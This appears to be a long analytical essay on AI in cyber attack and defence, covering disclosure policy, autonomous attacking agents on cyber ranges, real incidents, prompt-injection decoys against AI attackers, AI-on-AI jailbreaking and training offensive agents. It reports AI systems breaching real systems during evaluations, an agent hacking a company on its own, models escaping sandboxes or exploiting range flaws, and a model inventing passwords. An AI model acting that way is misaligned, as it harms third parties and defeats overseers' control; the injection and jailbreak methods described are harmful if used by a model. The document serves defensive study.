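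Calif took its findings to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development. Over several months, they arranged for the largest web hosts to receive fixes before everyone else. When word of the flaws got out early, the PHP project brought its public release forward to 21 October. The foundation has blamed consensus decision-making and a shortage of specialists for months of delay on one flaw, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

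The maintainers knew where the code was wrong but not what an attacker could do with it. This is good evidence that somebody involved in repairs needs hands-on knowledge, at least when there are more flaws than people to fix them. But the case does not support publishing an exploit to get a flaw fixed, because Calif only had to convince the maintainers and could do that in private.

Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches were released, while the details were still being kept secret, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

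After the release, many people tried to attack, but few are known to have succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses by 26 October. Another researcher confirmed 35 successful attacks, but on a decoy server set up to be easy to attack. The security company Trail of Bits did not release the exploit it had built, which reportedly worked on ordinary servers.

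Two days later, the security company Dream reported that an attacker had taken full control of 25 servers, three of them in a network with links to the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) quotes Dream's finding that the exploit was custom-made, not copied from a public one. The attacker also had AI tools, including a coding agent.

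Withholding the best exploits may therefore have hindered attackers who depend on other people's tools, but one capable attacker managed without them. Whittaker credits coordinated disclosure with preventing many break-ins, but adds that the flaws were hard to exploit. Early fixes at large hosts, the difficulty of the attack and the decision to keep exploits private all tended to reduce break-ins, and the figures are not enough to determine which mattered most.

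The PHP Foundation left the fix for another flaw to a routine release, saying that exploiting it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). The flaw had become public two days after the October patches, and the project was still preparing the update on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The Foundation may have been right about the risk, but the maintainers had made a similar judgement in 2024 and been wrong.

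### Describing an attack without its text

Chen and colleagues suggest that a report to the owner of an AI system could describe the technique and the instruction it defeated, but leave out the full attack text. Nobody has tested this. It would stop the kind of copying measured in their main result, because they counted a text as reused only if it was identical apart from capital letters and spacing. Its usefulness depends on how many people would write their own version from the description.

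The near misses suggest that some would. Players rarely copied a near miss, but they later used related texts about as often as they did after a successful attack. They apparently took the idea from the near miss even though its wording was not worth keeping. Language models make this easier because a person can ask one to turn a description into an attack, unless the developer has restricted access to that capability.

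Seeing an attack could make defenders' repairs better or worse. Owners who came back after a breach ran an attack from the same family against their own defence in 42% of cases, which they could not have done with only a description. Ranum's alternative, detecting a flaw without exploiting it, works for ordinary software because a tool can look up the version number. Instructions to a language model have no version number that shows whether they resist an attack, so someone has to test them with one.

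Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would run the attack against the revised defence without letting the owner export the attack. The owner could still test the defence, but might keep rewording the instructions until that one attack failed. The tool could also run hidden variants, so that the owner would have to fix the general weakness. A description of the attack might even lead to better repairs than its full text, because an owner who is told only that the attack faked the end of the user's input has no particular string to block.

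Withholding the text of an attack would also hurt some defenders more than others. The recruiter can't retrain the model behind the CV reader, and a description of the attack is probably enough to make them ask the vendor for a fix or remove the system's access to email. The vendor's engineers need the text to reproduce the failure, and outside experts need it to test whether a new defence works. A sensible policy might give both groups the text immediately and give customers a summary, much as large hosts received the PHP fixes before the public did.

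An experiment could settle much of this by randomly giving owners the full text of an attack, a summary, or the full text only after they had changed their defence. The researchers would then count copied attacks and test every repaired defence with new attacks from the same family. In a game like Tensor Trust, a summary could be better even if it slowed repairs a little, because each repair protects one account while a copied attack threatens all the others. In a company whose staff have no reason to attack anyone, there would be little copying to prevent, and slower repairs would be a serious disadvantage.

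## Autonomous attackers in tests and real incidents

Players of Tensor Trust chose each target and submitted each attack by hand. An autonomous attacker does both itself, and the person running it may only have to name a goal. The owner of the login form faces an agent that reads each error message in seconds, runs overnight and can run as hundreds of copies against hundreds of websites.

Attempts can also be very cheap. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models' attacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, an attempt in which the model processes 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which people can download and run without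 their developers seeing what they do. The prices do not reflect how far each model got, although GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5 on one range.

### Three hundred attempts

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a company each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 95% when *n* is 300. At $1.19 each, 300 attempts would cost $357. At $85 each, they would cost $25,500. The 1% is an invented figure, but the calculation shows why a low price per attempt matters so much to defenders.

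Real attempts are not independent, because they all meet the same network with the same flaws. Here are three situations in which an attempt on a randomly chosen company has a 1% chance of success:

| Situation | Chance of a break-in after 300 attempts on one company |
|---|---|
| Every company has a flaw that the agent finds 1% of the time | 95% |
| One company in ten has a flaw that the agent finds 10% of the time | 10% |
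| One company in a hundred has a flaw that the agent always finds | 1% |

In the last case, an attacker who fails once should move on to another company. Trying again helps only if there is something to find and the agent sometimes misses it.

Attempts can also build on one another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model using another model's progress on the same system, which saved it time and money. RAND warns that agents may similarly get back into systems their owners have only partly patched. Defenders who notice early attempts can make later ones less likely to succeed by closing the route. Successes against different companies tend to occur together, because an exploit for one copy of cPanel may work on every unpatched copy.

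If an attacker has no chance of success on each attempt, repeated attempts don't help. Parameterised queries reduce the chance of SQL injection to zero, whereas a filter that stops 99% of attacks still leaves some chance on each attempt. Persistent attackers that cost little to run therefore strengthen the case for systems that are secure by construction, which most programmers can use with little offensive knowledge.

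### The Zero Energy tests

The Institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. In earlier ranges, the builders deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could find and exploit a route themselves.

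The Institute tested three OpenAI models and published the results in December 2026:

| Model | Runs that broke into the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even that would be very high for a network with no planted weakness. The split between the models suggests that whether a model was good enough for this network mattered more than luck, which is another reason not to treat attempts as coin tosses.

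The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site's account of the test, adds that the network had automated security controls but no staff watching it. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the Institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.

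The lack of internet access made the task harder for the models. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The Institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. The next version of the test will assess attackers who start outside the network separately from those who already have access.

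Experts in offensive security designed this network, and the models still found routes the designers had not planned. The extra access may explain some of this, but it came from an ordinary configuration mistake that the experts' knowledge of attacks had not prevented. Both Astra models also did what the Institute calls original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. This is much of a human vulnerability researcher's work, and the Institute had not seen it in its ranges before.

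Progress had been quick. An earlier range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on about 20 machines. The AI Security Institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

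*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, includes a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group, called Elite.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. The group got Claude to take part by presenting the work as defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

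*The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, an article about the case by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, concludes that the adversary no longer "needs a human". That goes further than Anthropic's account, in which people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools, so defenders faced familiar techniques at an unusual pace.

Some of the 2026 cases involved no criminal or spy. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported in July that an OpenAI system trained to look for vulnerabilities had hacked another company on its own. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the consultancy Booz Allen cites that month's breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as the first time a model completed a whole attack outside a laboratory.

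Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A threat model that lists only people who want to steal something would omit these cases. The protective rules would have been the same, however, because an exposed password is as dangerous when a spy finds it as when a model does.

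On 22 September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. In a post on 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

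Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen at least about eightfold. AI is suspected in many of these cases, but a count of breaches cannot show how many involved an agent or how many the victims could have prevented.

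On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning adds to the evidence that such attacks are under way, but it does not measure how often they succeed.

The Zero Energy network followed many standard defensive practices, yet both Astra models broke into it in every completed run. This seems to conflict with the NCSC's reassurance, but the attackers were different. The Institute used two of the strongest models in existence, without their safeguards and with a head start, while many of the criminals the NCSC describes were using cheap open models. On The Last Ones, the Institute found open models about seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds for harder networks, criminals could have a model like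 GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, and good practice might then stop a smaller share of attacks.

### Chismon on why defence is slower

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have only technical problems and defenders have only political ones. An attacker has to find out whether an exploit exists for a vulnerability, or how to avoid detection, while a defender may know what to do and still need other people to pay for it, put it ahead of their own work or give permission.

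Martin adds that automated tools do well with clear signals of success, which attackers get when an exploit works or malware contacts its owner. Defensive work often has no such signal. If nobody breaks in this month, a new firewall rule may have kept attackers out, or perhaps nobody tried.

Mistakes also usually have worse consequences for defenders than for attackers. An attacker's failed attempt usually does no further harm to the attacker, but defenders act on live systems. A bad patch can disconnect everyone who works from home, and a bad firewall rule can stop the business taking orders. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that some board members would hardly distinguish a botched defence that shuts down the company's IT from a successful attack.

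NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit, and calls for urgent investment. Administrators rarely need hacking knowledge to recognise that an outdated server is a risk, but they may wait several years for the money to replace it.

The contrast between attack and defence is slightly less sharp than Flake's maxim suggests. Anthropic reported that Claude had sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the spies had to check its results. It is no easier to test automatically whether a stolen document is worth having than whether a network is safe. Some defensive work also has a clear test of success, such as whether a patch stops a known exploit.

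### Whether authority matters more than offensive knowledge

If Chismon is right, a course in attacking would do little to help an analyst who is not allowed to disconnect a server. Authority and speed were not enough either in CISA's paired tests. The water utility's staff were allowed to disconnect servers and slowed the testers down, but they still lost control of their network.

A simple calculation shows where each helps. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is a real intrusion, *L* the loss if an intruder stays and *C* the cost of disconnecting something without good reason. If disconnecting it would prevent the whole loss, it is worth doing when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

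*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

As an invented example, suppose an intruder would cost a company £100,000 and disconnecting one laptop by mistake would cost £200. An analyst should then disconnect the laptop whenever the chance of an intrusion is above about 0.2%. The analyst needs permission to do this but hardly needs to understand the attack. Shutting down remote access for everyone unnecessarily might cost £50,000, so the chance of an intrusion would have to be above a third. Knowledge of attacks is valuable for this decision because the analyst has to understand the traces in the logs to tell a 20% chance from a 50% chance.

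Companies can decide much of this in advance. Chismon's post gives a framework for judging whether to automate a defensive action, based on the action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating a laptop does well on all five, since it affects one person and takes a minute to undo. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence, and considers autonomous defence still too unreliable to depend on. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper about energy systems, similarly proposes that autonomous defences work within limits set by human judgement, with explicit thresholds for calling in a person.

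The people who write those rules still need to know which actions would hinder an intruder. Isolating a laptop does little if the intruder has already copied a password that works from any machine. Offensive knowledge then matters mostly in planning, when a few people can use it to help everyone who later has to act quickly.

It is uncertain how much time defenders have. In half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, the attack took at least 15 hours, which would give a staffed security team several chances to notice it. But nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, and the test did not measure stealth. Attackers began exploiting the WordPress flaw about 90 minutes after the patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the NCSC expects attackers to run fully autonomous operations soon, leaving fewer opportunities to detect and respond. The NCSC's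 planned defence, Cyber Shield, includes attacking agents as well as defending ones.

Analysts and responders, then, probably need permission to act more urgently than they need skill at attacking. This is not true of testers, because they cannot use authority to find out whether a filter works.

### How AI attackers choose steps, and where they go wrong

Like any agent, an attacking agent chooses its next command based on a prompt that includes the results of earlier commands, so part of that prompt comes from its target. If a server reports that it is running an old version of some program, the agent will probably look for a flaw in that version, even if the report is false.

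*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) lists several weaknesses of attacking AI agents that defenders can use. The agents trust what they read, have limited memory, share the biases of their training data and tend to keep following one promising lead. Human intruders have some of these weaknesses too, but they are less likely to obey an instruction hidden in a web page.

Agents can also leave different traces from people and ordinary attack scripts. A model answers an unexpected question in a second or two, faster than a person could type, and an ordinary script cannot answer it. Other signs are too spread out for one defender to see. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that attackers can restart a session as soon as it looks suspicious, change their tools and mix their traffic with real defensive work. No single company's logs then contain the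 whole operation, so companies would have to share what they see.

### Decoys and planted text

The simplest decoy is a false password that no employee has any reason to use. If someone tries to log in with it, the defenders know that an intruder has been reading their files. The decoy avoids most of the false alarms that make real alerts hard to find, and it works on both human attackers and AI agents. Choosing where to put it takes a little offensive knowledge. The testers in the Bank of England's programme found passwords in spreadsheets and on shared drives, so those would be good places.

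Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, built a decoy server to find out how many real attackers were AI agents. They planted text that asked the visitor to do something only a language model would be likely to do, and timed the replies. In about three months, the server recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and identified 8 possible agents, or about one in a million. The method misses agents that ignore the text, so there may have been more. The trial took place well before the rise in autumn 2026, and repeating it would be the most direct way to measure how common agents have become.

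Defenders can plant text to mislead an agent as well as to detect it. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tested a system called Mantis, which offers attackers decoy services that look easy to break into. When an agent attacks a decoy, Mantis adds a prompt injection to the reply and hides it from any person watching the screen. The injection either keeps the agent busy with pointless work or gets it to expose the attacker's own computer. In the experiments, Mantis was effective against AI-driven attacks more than 95% of the time.

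This defence requires offensive knowledge, since somebody had to know how to write injections that succeed. Like any defence that depends on deceiving a model, it may stop working when the model or its instructions change. The agents in the experiments ran on models from 2024, and more recent models resist many injections that used to work. An attacker could also instruct an agent to expect planted text. The 95% score was measured against attackers who had not prepared for the defence, so, much like a filter's score on a static attack set, it may not hold against attackers who adapt. Breaking into the attacker's computer would also be illegal in many countries, and the computer might belong to another victim.

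Decoys may still help when attackers know about them. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which more than 130 professional red teamers attacked networks over two days. Some networks contained decoys, and the researchers told some participants that deception might be in use. Attackers changed their behaviour most when decoys were present and they had been told about possible deception, presumably because they started to doubt real machines too.

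Agents might react differently, because doubt hinders an attacker less when it is cheap to run and can keep trying. The Institute could test this by adding decoys to half of the runs on a range like Zero Energy and telling half of the agents in each group about them. The results would be most useful with a security team present, because the alarms that decoys trigger only help if someone responds.

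### AI systems that attack other AI systems

Mantis targets an attacker's AI system, and criminals can do the same to a company's. Google DeepMind's swarms of attacking agents have shown that this can work in tests of prompt injection. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested jailbreaks in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They gave four models written instructions and let each converse with nine target models, without human help, to try to get answers to 70 harmful requests.

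For 68 of the 70 requests (97%), at least one pairing of attacker and target produced a fully harmful answer. That figure is high partly because each request was tried with 36 pairings. DeepSeek-V3 gave fully harmful answers to 90% of the requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet to fewer than 3%. All of these models are now old, but the gap illustrates that attempts are not independent, since more conversations would have helped far more against one target than the other.

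In February 2026, an account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, attacked several software projects. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude. The security company StepSecurity reported that the account ran its own commands in some of the projects by exploiting mistakes in the scripts that automatically test new code. In one project, the account also targeted an AI code reviewer, which was also running on Claude, by rewriting its instruction file. The reviewer identified the change as a prompt injection and refused to follow the new instructions.

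## Training AI systems to attack for the sake of defence

The defenders in those cases were responding to other people's attacking agents. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders should train attacking agents of their own. This extends to machines the old claim that human defenders need offensive knowledge.

### The case for attacking agents

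The argument starts from the cost of labour. A sophisticated exploit could take experts months to build, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or ran the same crude tool against everybody. A small company with unusual software was fairly safe from a tailored attack because it wasn't worth an expert's time. An attempt pays when

*pG* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is what the attacker gains and *c* is the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking into the small company earns $2,000. If an expert's time costs $500, the attempt needs a 25% chance of success to be worthwhile. If an agent does the work for $5, a chance of 0.25% is enough.

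Zhuo and colleagues then examine the limits that developers place on their models. A model trained on data without exploits can still work out new ones from the code it is given. People can jailbreak a model that refuses to help, or undo its safety training if they have their own copy. Filters that check one answer at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Restricting who may use a model works only until somebody leaks it or builds another one as good. They conclude that determined criminals will get capable agents, so defenders should attack copies of their own systems at the same scale to predict what those agents will do.

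The paper proposes that researchers build benchmarks covering a whole attack, from the first scan to control of the network, and the whole work of defence. It also proposes that developers train agents specifically to attack. Most attacking agents at the time were general models that followed a workflow set by experts and did not improve with experience. Cyber ranges suit this training because an exploit either works or fails, which gives the agent a clear signal to learn from.

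The last proposal is to confine agents according to their skill. Developers would test each version, and the most capable would run only in audited cyber ranges that are cut off from the internet and log everything the agents do. Developers would turn the findings into patches, tests and training material for separate agents that can only detect, diagnose and repair flaws, and could release those agents widely.

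Zhuo and colleagues also discuss objections to their argument. Training agents may be harder in security than in other fields, because records of real attacks are scarce, labelling them requires experts, and agents handle specialised security tools poorly. Criminals may avoid agents that are unreliable or easy to notice, though Zhuo and colleagues reply that phishing kits were also unreliable at first and still made money. Progress in AI may also stall for lack of money, but they think it is risky to plan on that.

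### How the premises have held up

The paper, dated 4 February 2026, described the discovery of unknown flaws by specially trained agents as "underexplored". A day later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had already found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source code with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Opus 4.6 is a general-purpose model, so defenders may not need to train a specialised attacker to find such flaws.

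The benchmark scores in the paper are also out of date. The best score it lists on CyberGym, where an agent gets a whole software project and must produce an input that triggers a flaw, is 28.9%. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) puts the current figure at over 85%, up from under 20% at the start of 2025. Zhuo and colleagues also complained that no benchmark tested how well agents chain exploits together. The AI Security Institute's ranges now test this, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest one in all 12 runs. The paper's other attack scores, such as 12.5% on CVE-bench, a set of known web flaws, do not show what such a model can do.

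Criminals have begun to use agents, as the paper predicted, but they mostly target familiar weaknesses. Defenders can anticipate those attacks without an attacking agent of their own.

Limits on models won't stop a determined attacker, but the lag between open and closed models suggests they can delay one. The delay is useful if defenders repair their systems in the meantime.

Zhuo and colleagues' conclusion is the weakest step in their argument. They consider safeguards on AI models and deliberately leave aside ordinary security engineering. The failure of those safeguards doesn't show that defenders "must" teach agents to hack, because defenders can also remove whole classes of flaw, for example by using parameterised queries. Agents that can hack could still be very useful for defending the many systems that nobody has rebuilt this way.

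### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best public test of how well AI can both find and repair flaws is a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. A system could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch, because a good patch saves a maintainer more work.

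Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. They also found 25 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 12 of them, according to *SoK*, a later analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026).

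The systems mostly attacked first and repaired afterwards. They triggered a flaw, used the crash report to trace the cause, wrote a patch and reran the attack to see whether it still worked. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, saw evidence that finding a flaw may help a system to repair it. The failures fit this view, since four of the seven Java flaws that went unpatched were infinite loops, which leave little trace of where the mistake is.

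One program was a partial counterexample. It had five buffer overflows in one large function, all with the same pattern, and three systems patched some that they had never managed to trigger. Once a system recognised the pattern, it could repair the other overflows without attacking each one.

A patch that stops the attack may still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler repair agents a working attack on each planted flaw, then had two experts check the patches that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code, a general coding agent, and 26 of 57 from the other agent. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, for example by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. Others closed one route to a flaw but missed another. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the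 edges, and another introduced a memory leak.

The more accurate contest systems did better, but about 16% to 21% of their patches were still wrong. One team submitted no wrong patches. Its system fed each repaired program unusual inputs for five minutes, in effect attacking the repair, though the team may also have chosen easier flaws to patch. All these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are probably lower now. The planted flaws weren't exceptionally difficult, and ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of the 63.

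### Strong models for defenders in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had produced more than 10,000 findings by June, when the company expanded the project. OpenAI had launched a security agent called Aardvark in late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft use agents internally to find and repair flaws, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*.

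Reviewers could not keep up with the findings. In the six months to October, Anthropic's models flagged over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and staff and outside experts reviewed about 6,000 of them. At that rate, reviewing the rest would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing else.

In November, the security company VulnCheck published a critical count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger then listed 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes. It had gained nearly 12,000 of those findings and 15 of the fixes in the previous two months.

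These figures make repair look rarer than it is. The larger number seems to count what Anthropic (2026) calls candidates, which are all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws found, before anyone checks them. The ledger also appears incomplete, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, about twice the number of listed fixes. Even so, 15 more fixes in two months is very few.

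VulnCheck also questions how Anthropic can report that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real when so many turn out to be duplicates. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer decides not to fix the flaw. The percentage is therefore a reasonable measure of whether the model is right about the code, but a poor measure of how much the findings help maintainers, who gain little from a second report of the same flaw.

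By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 recorded flaws, although some attacks go unnoticed and early repairs may have prevented others. An attacking agent can show that a flaw exists, and perhaps that an exploit works, but not that any criminal will use it. Defenders who want to predict attacks therefore also have to study how criminals behave.

TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was giving $35 million in credits to open-source security. The grants cover patching, automating patching in ways other projects can copy, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Such designs would reduce the need for flaw-finding agents, at least for the flaws they prevent.

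### Agents that attack and defend at the same time

DARPA's systems repaired programs that nobody else was attacking. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which agents had to defend under attack. It consisted of 23 matches of 15 minutes each. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to break into the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

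The 23 matches gave 46 results, one for each team:

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both, and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

The 54.3% is the share of teams that patched at least one flaw, not the share of flaws patched. The difference between the patching and break-in rates was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but it disappeared when a successful defence also required keeping services running. Under the strictest definition, the attackers were ahead, though not significantly. With so few matches, the true difference under that definition could be anything from about 4 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers'. The contest therefore doesn't show that the two sides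 are equal.

The tasks weren't equally hard either. The defending agent started with full control of its machine, while the attacking agent had only a network address. Most of the failures on the strictest definition also happened without an intrusion. Attackers got into 13 machines. Of the 33 teams whose machines stayed secure, only 7 met all the conditions. The other 26 had patched nothing or had lost some of their service, often because the defending agent changed settings unrelated to the flaw. Chismon's warning about defensive mistakes on live systems applies to these agents too.

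The published results also allow a rough check on whether attacking helped a team to defend. Because the two machines were identical, a team that broke into its opponent's had found a flaw in its own. Of the 13 teams that broke in, 8 patched something (62%), compared with 17 of the other 33 (52%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Four teams broke into the opponent's machine while their own defending agent found nothing wrong with its copy. The two agents may not have shared what they learned, in which case one's skill could not help the other. Zhuo and colleagues' plan depends on passing that knowledge on, and this contest did not test how well that works.

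Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and Alias Robotics, the company behind the study, makes the software that ran the agents. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a later position paper on EU product rules, overstates the result by saying that defending agents "out-patch attackers", which was true only on the loosest definition.

### Leaks, accidents and small defenders

A trained attacking agent might leak. Zhuo and colleagues dismiss restrictions on access to ordinary models because such models leak or get copied, yet they rely on restrictions to contain a more dangerous one. They could reply that a sealed range controls what an agent can reach as well as who can use it. They could also say that criminals will have similar agents before long, so defenders would lose some months of advantage if one leaked. But defenders need those months because repairs take so long.

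A defence-only agent may also not be as harmless as the plan requires, because an agent that finds a flaw and explains its cause has done much of an attacker's work. Anthropic's scanning product is a more modest version of the idea. According to TNW, customers receive the results of a scan by Mythos but cannot use the model for anything else. This makes misuse harder, provided customers can scan only code they are responsible for.

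Accidents are a more immediate problem, since models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. The Record, which published Martin's account of this, also reported in September that Google's Gemini had breached three companies during a security test. Zhuo and colleagues' plan forbids any connection to the internet, but the accidents show how hard such rules are to follow, even for companies with plenty of money and expertise. Sealed ranges can have faults too, as the configuration mistake in Zero Energy showed.

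Training could make this worse. An agent rewarded whenever it gets in may learn to exploit mistakes in the range itself, and Zhuo and colleagues cite research in which agents took such shortcuts on hacking benchmarks. Developers can train against some of this behaviour. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November model is better at finding flaws and less inclined to break out of its test environment. Greater skill therefore need not bring more escapes, but a model that is less inclined to escape in controlled tests still poses some risk.

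Vetting users reduces the risk of misuse but leaves many defenders out. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access. The company also offers free scans to open-source projects, but its *OSS Scanner* page says that it usually turns down new projects and that the service is for maintainers who can already keep up with serious reports. A volunteer with a long backlog would get little from it, even though their project may be the least secure.

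Small defenders do benefit indirectly when a large company's agent finds a flaw in a widely used library, because everyone who installs the update is safer. But this does not help the owner of a login form that one programmer wrote for one website. Zhuo and colleagues expect cheap attacks to endanger such custom systems most, so an access scheme limited to important software would miss much of the problem they describe.

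Free tools might fill part of the gap. DARPA's finalists agreed to publish their systems, but those systems ran on large cloud clusters and cost hundreds of dollars per challenge, which Zhang and colleagues consider a barrier for individuals and small teams. Mayoral-Vilches proposes defending agents that owners run on their own equipment and describes tests on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. Alias Robotics sells such products, so an independent test would be more convincing. A small business might do better with a hosting company that runs the agents for all its customers, much as large hosts installed the PHP fixes for theirs.

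### What people still have to judge

Computer Weekly reports that the attacking and defending agents in the NCSC's planned Cyber Shield would not necessarily need human intervention. Zhuo and colleagues propose something similar. Chismon, at the NCSC, thinks a person must still be accountable for each defensive action, and Anthropic's scanning product requires a person to approve every patch.

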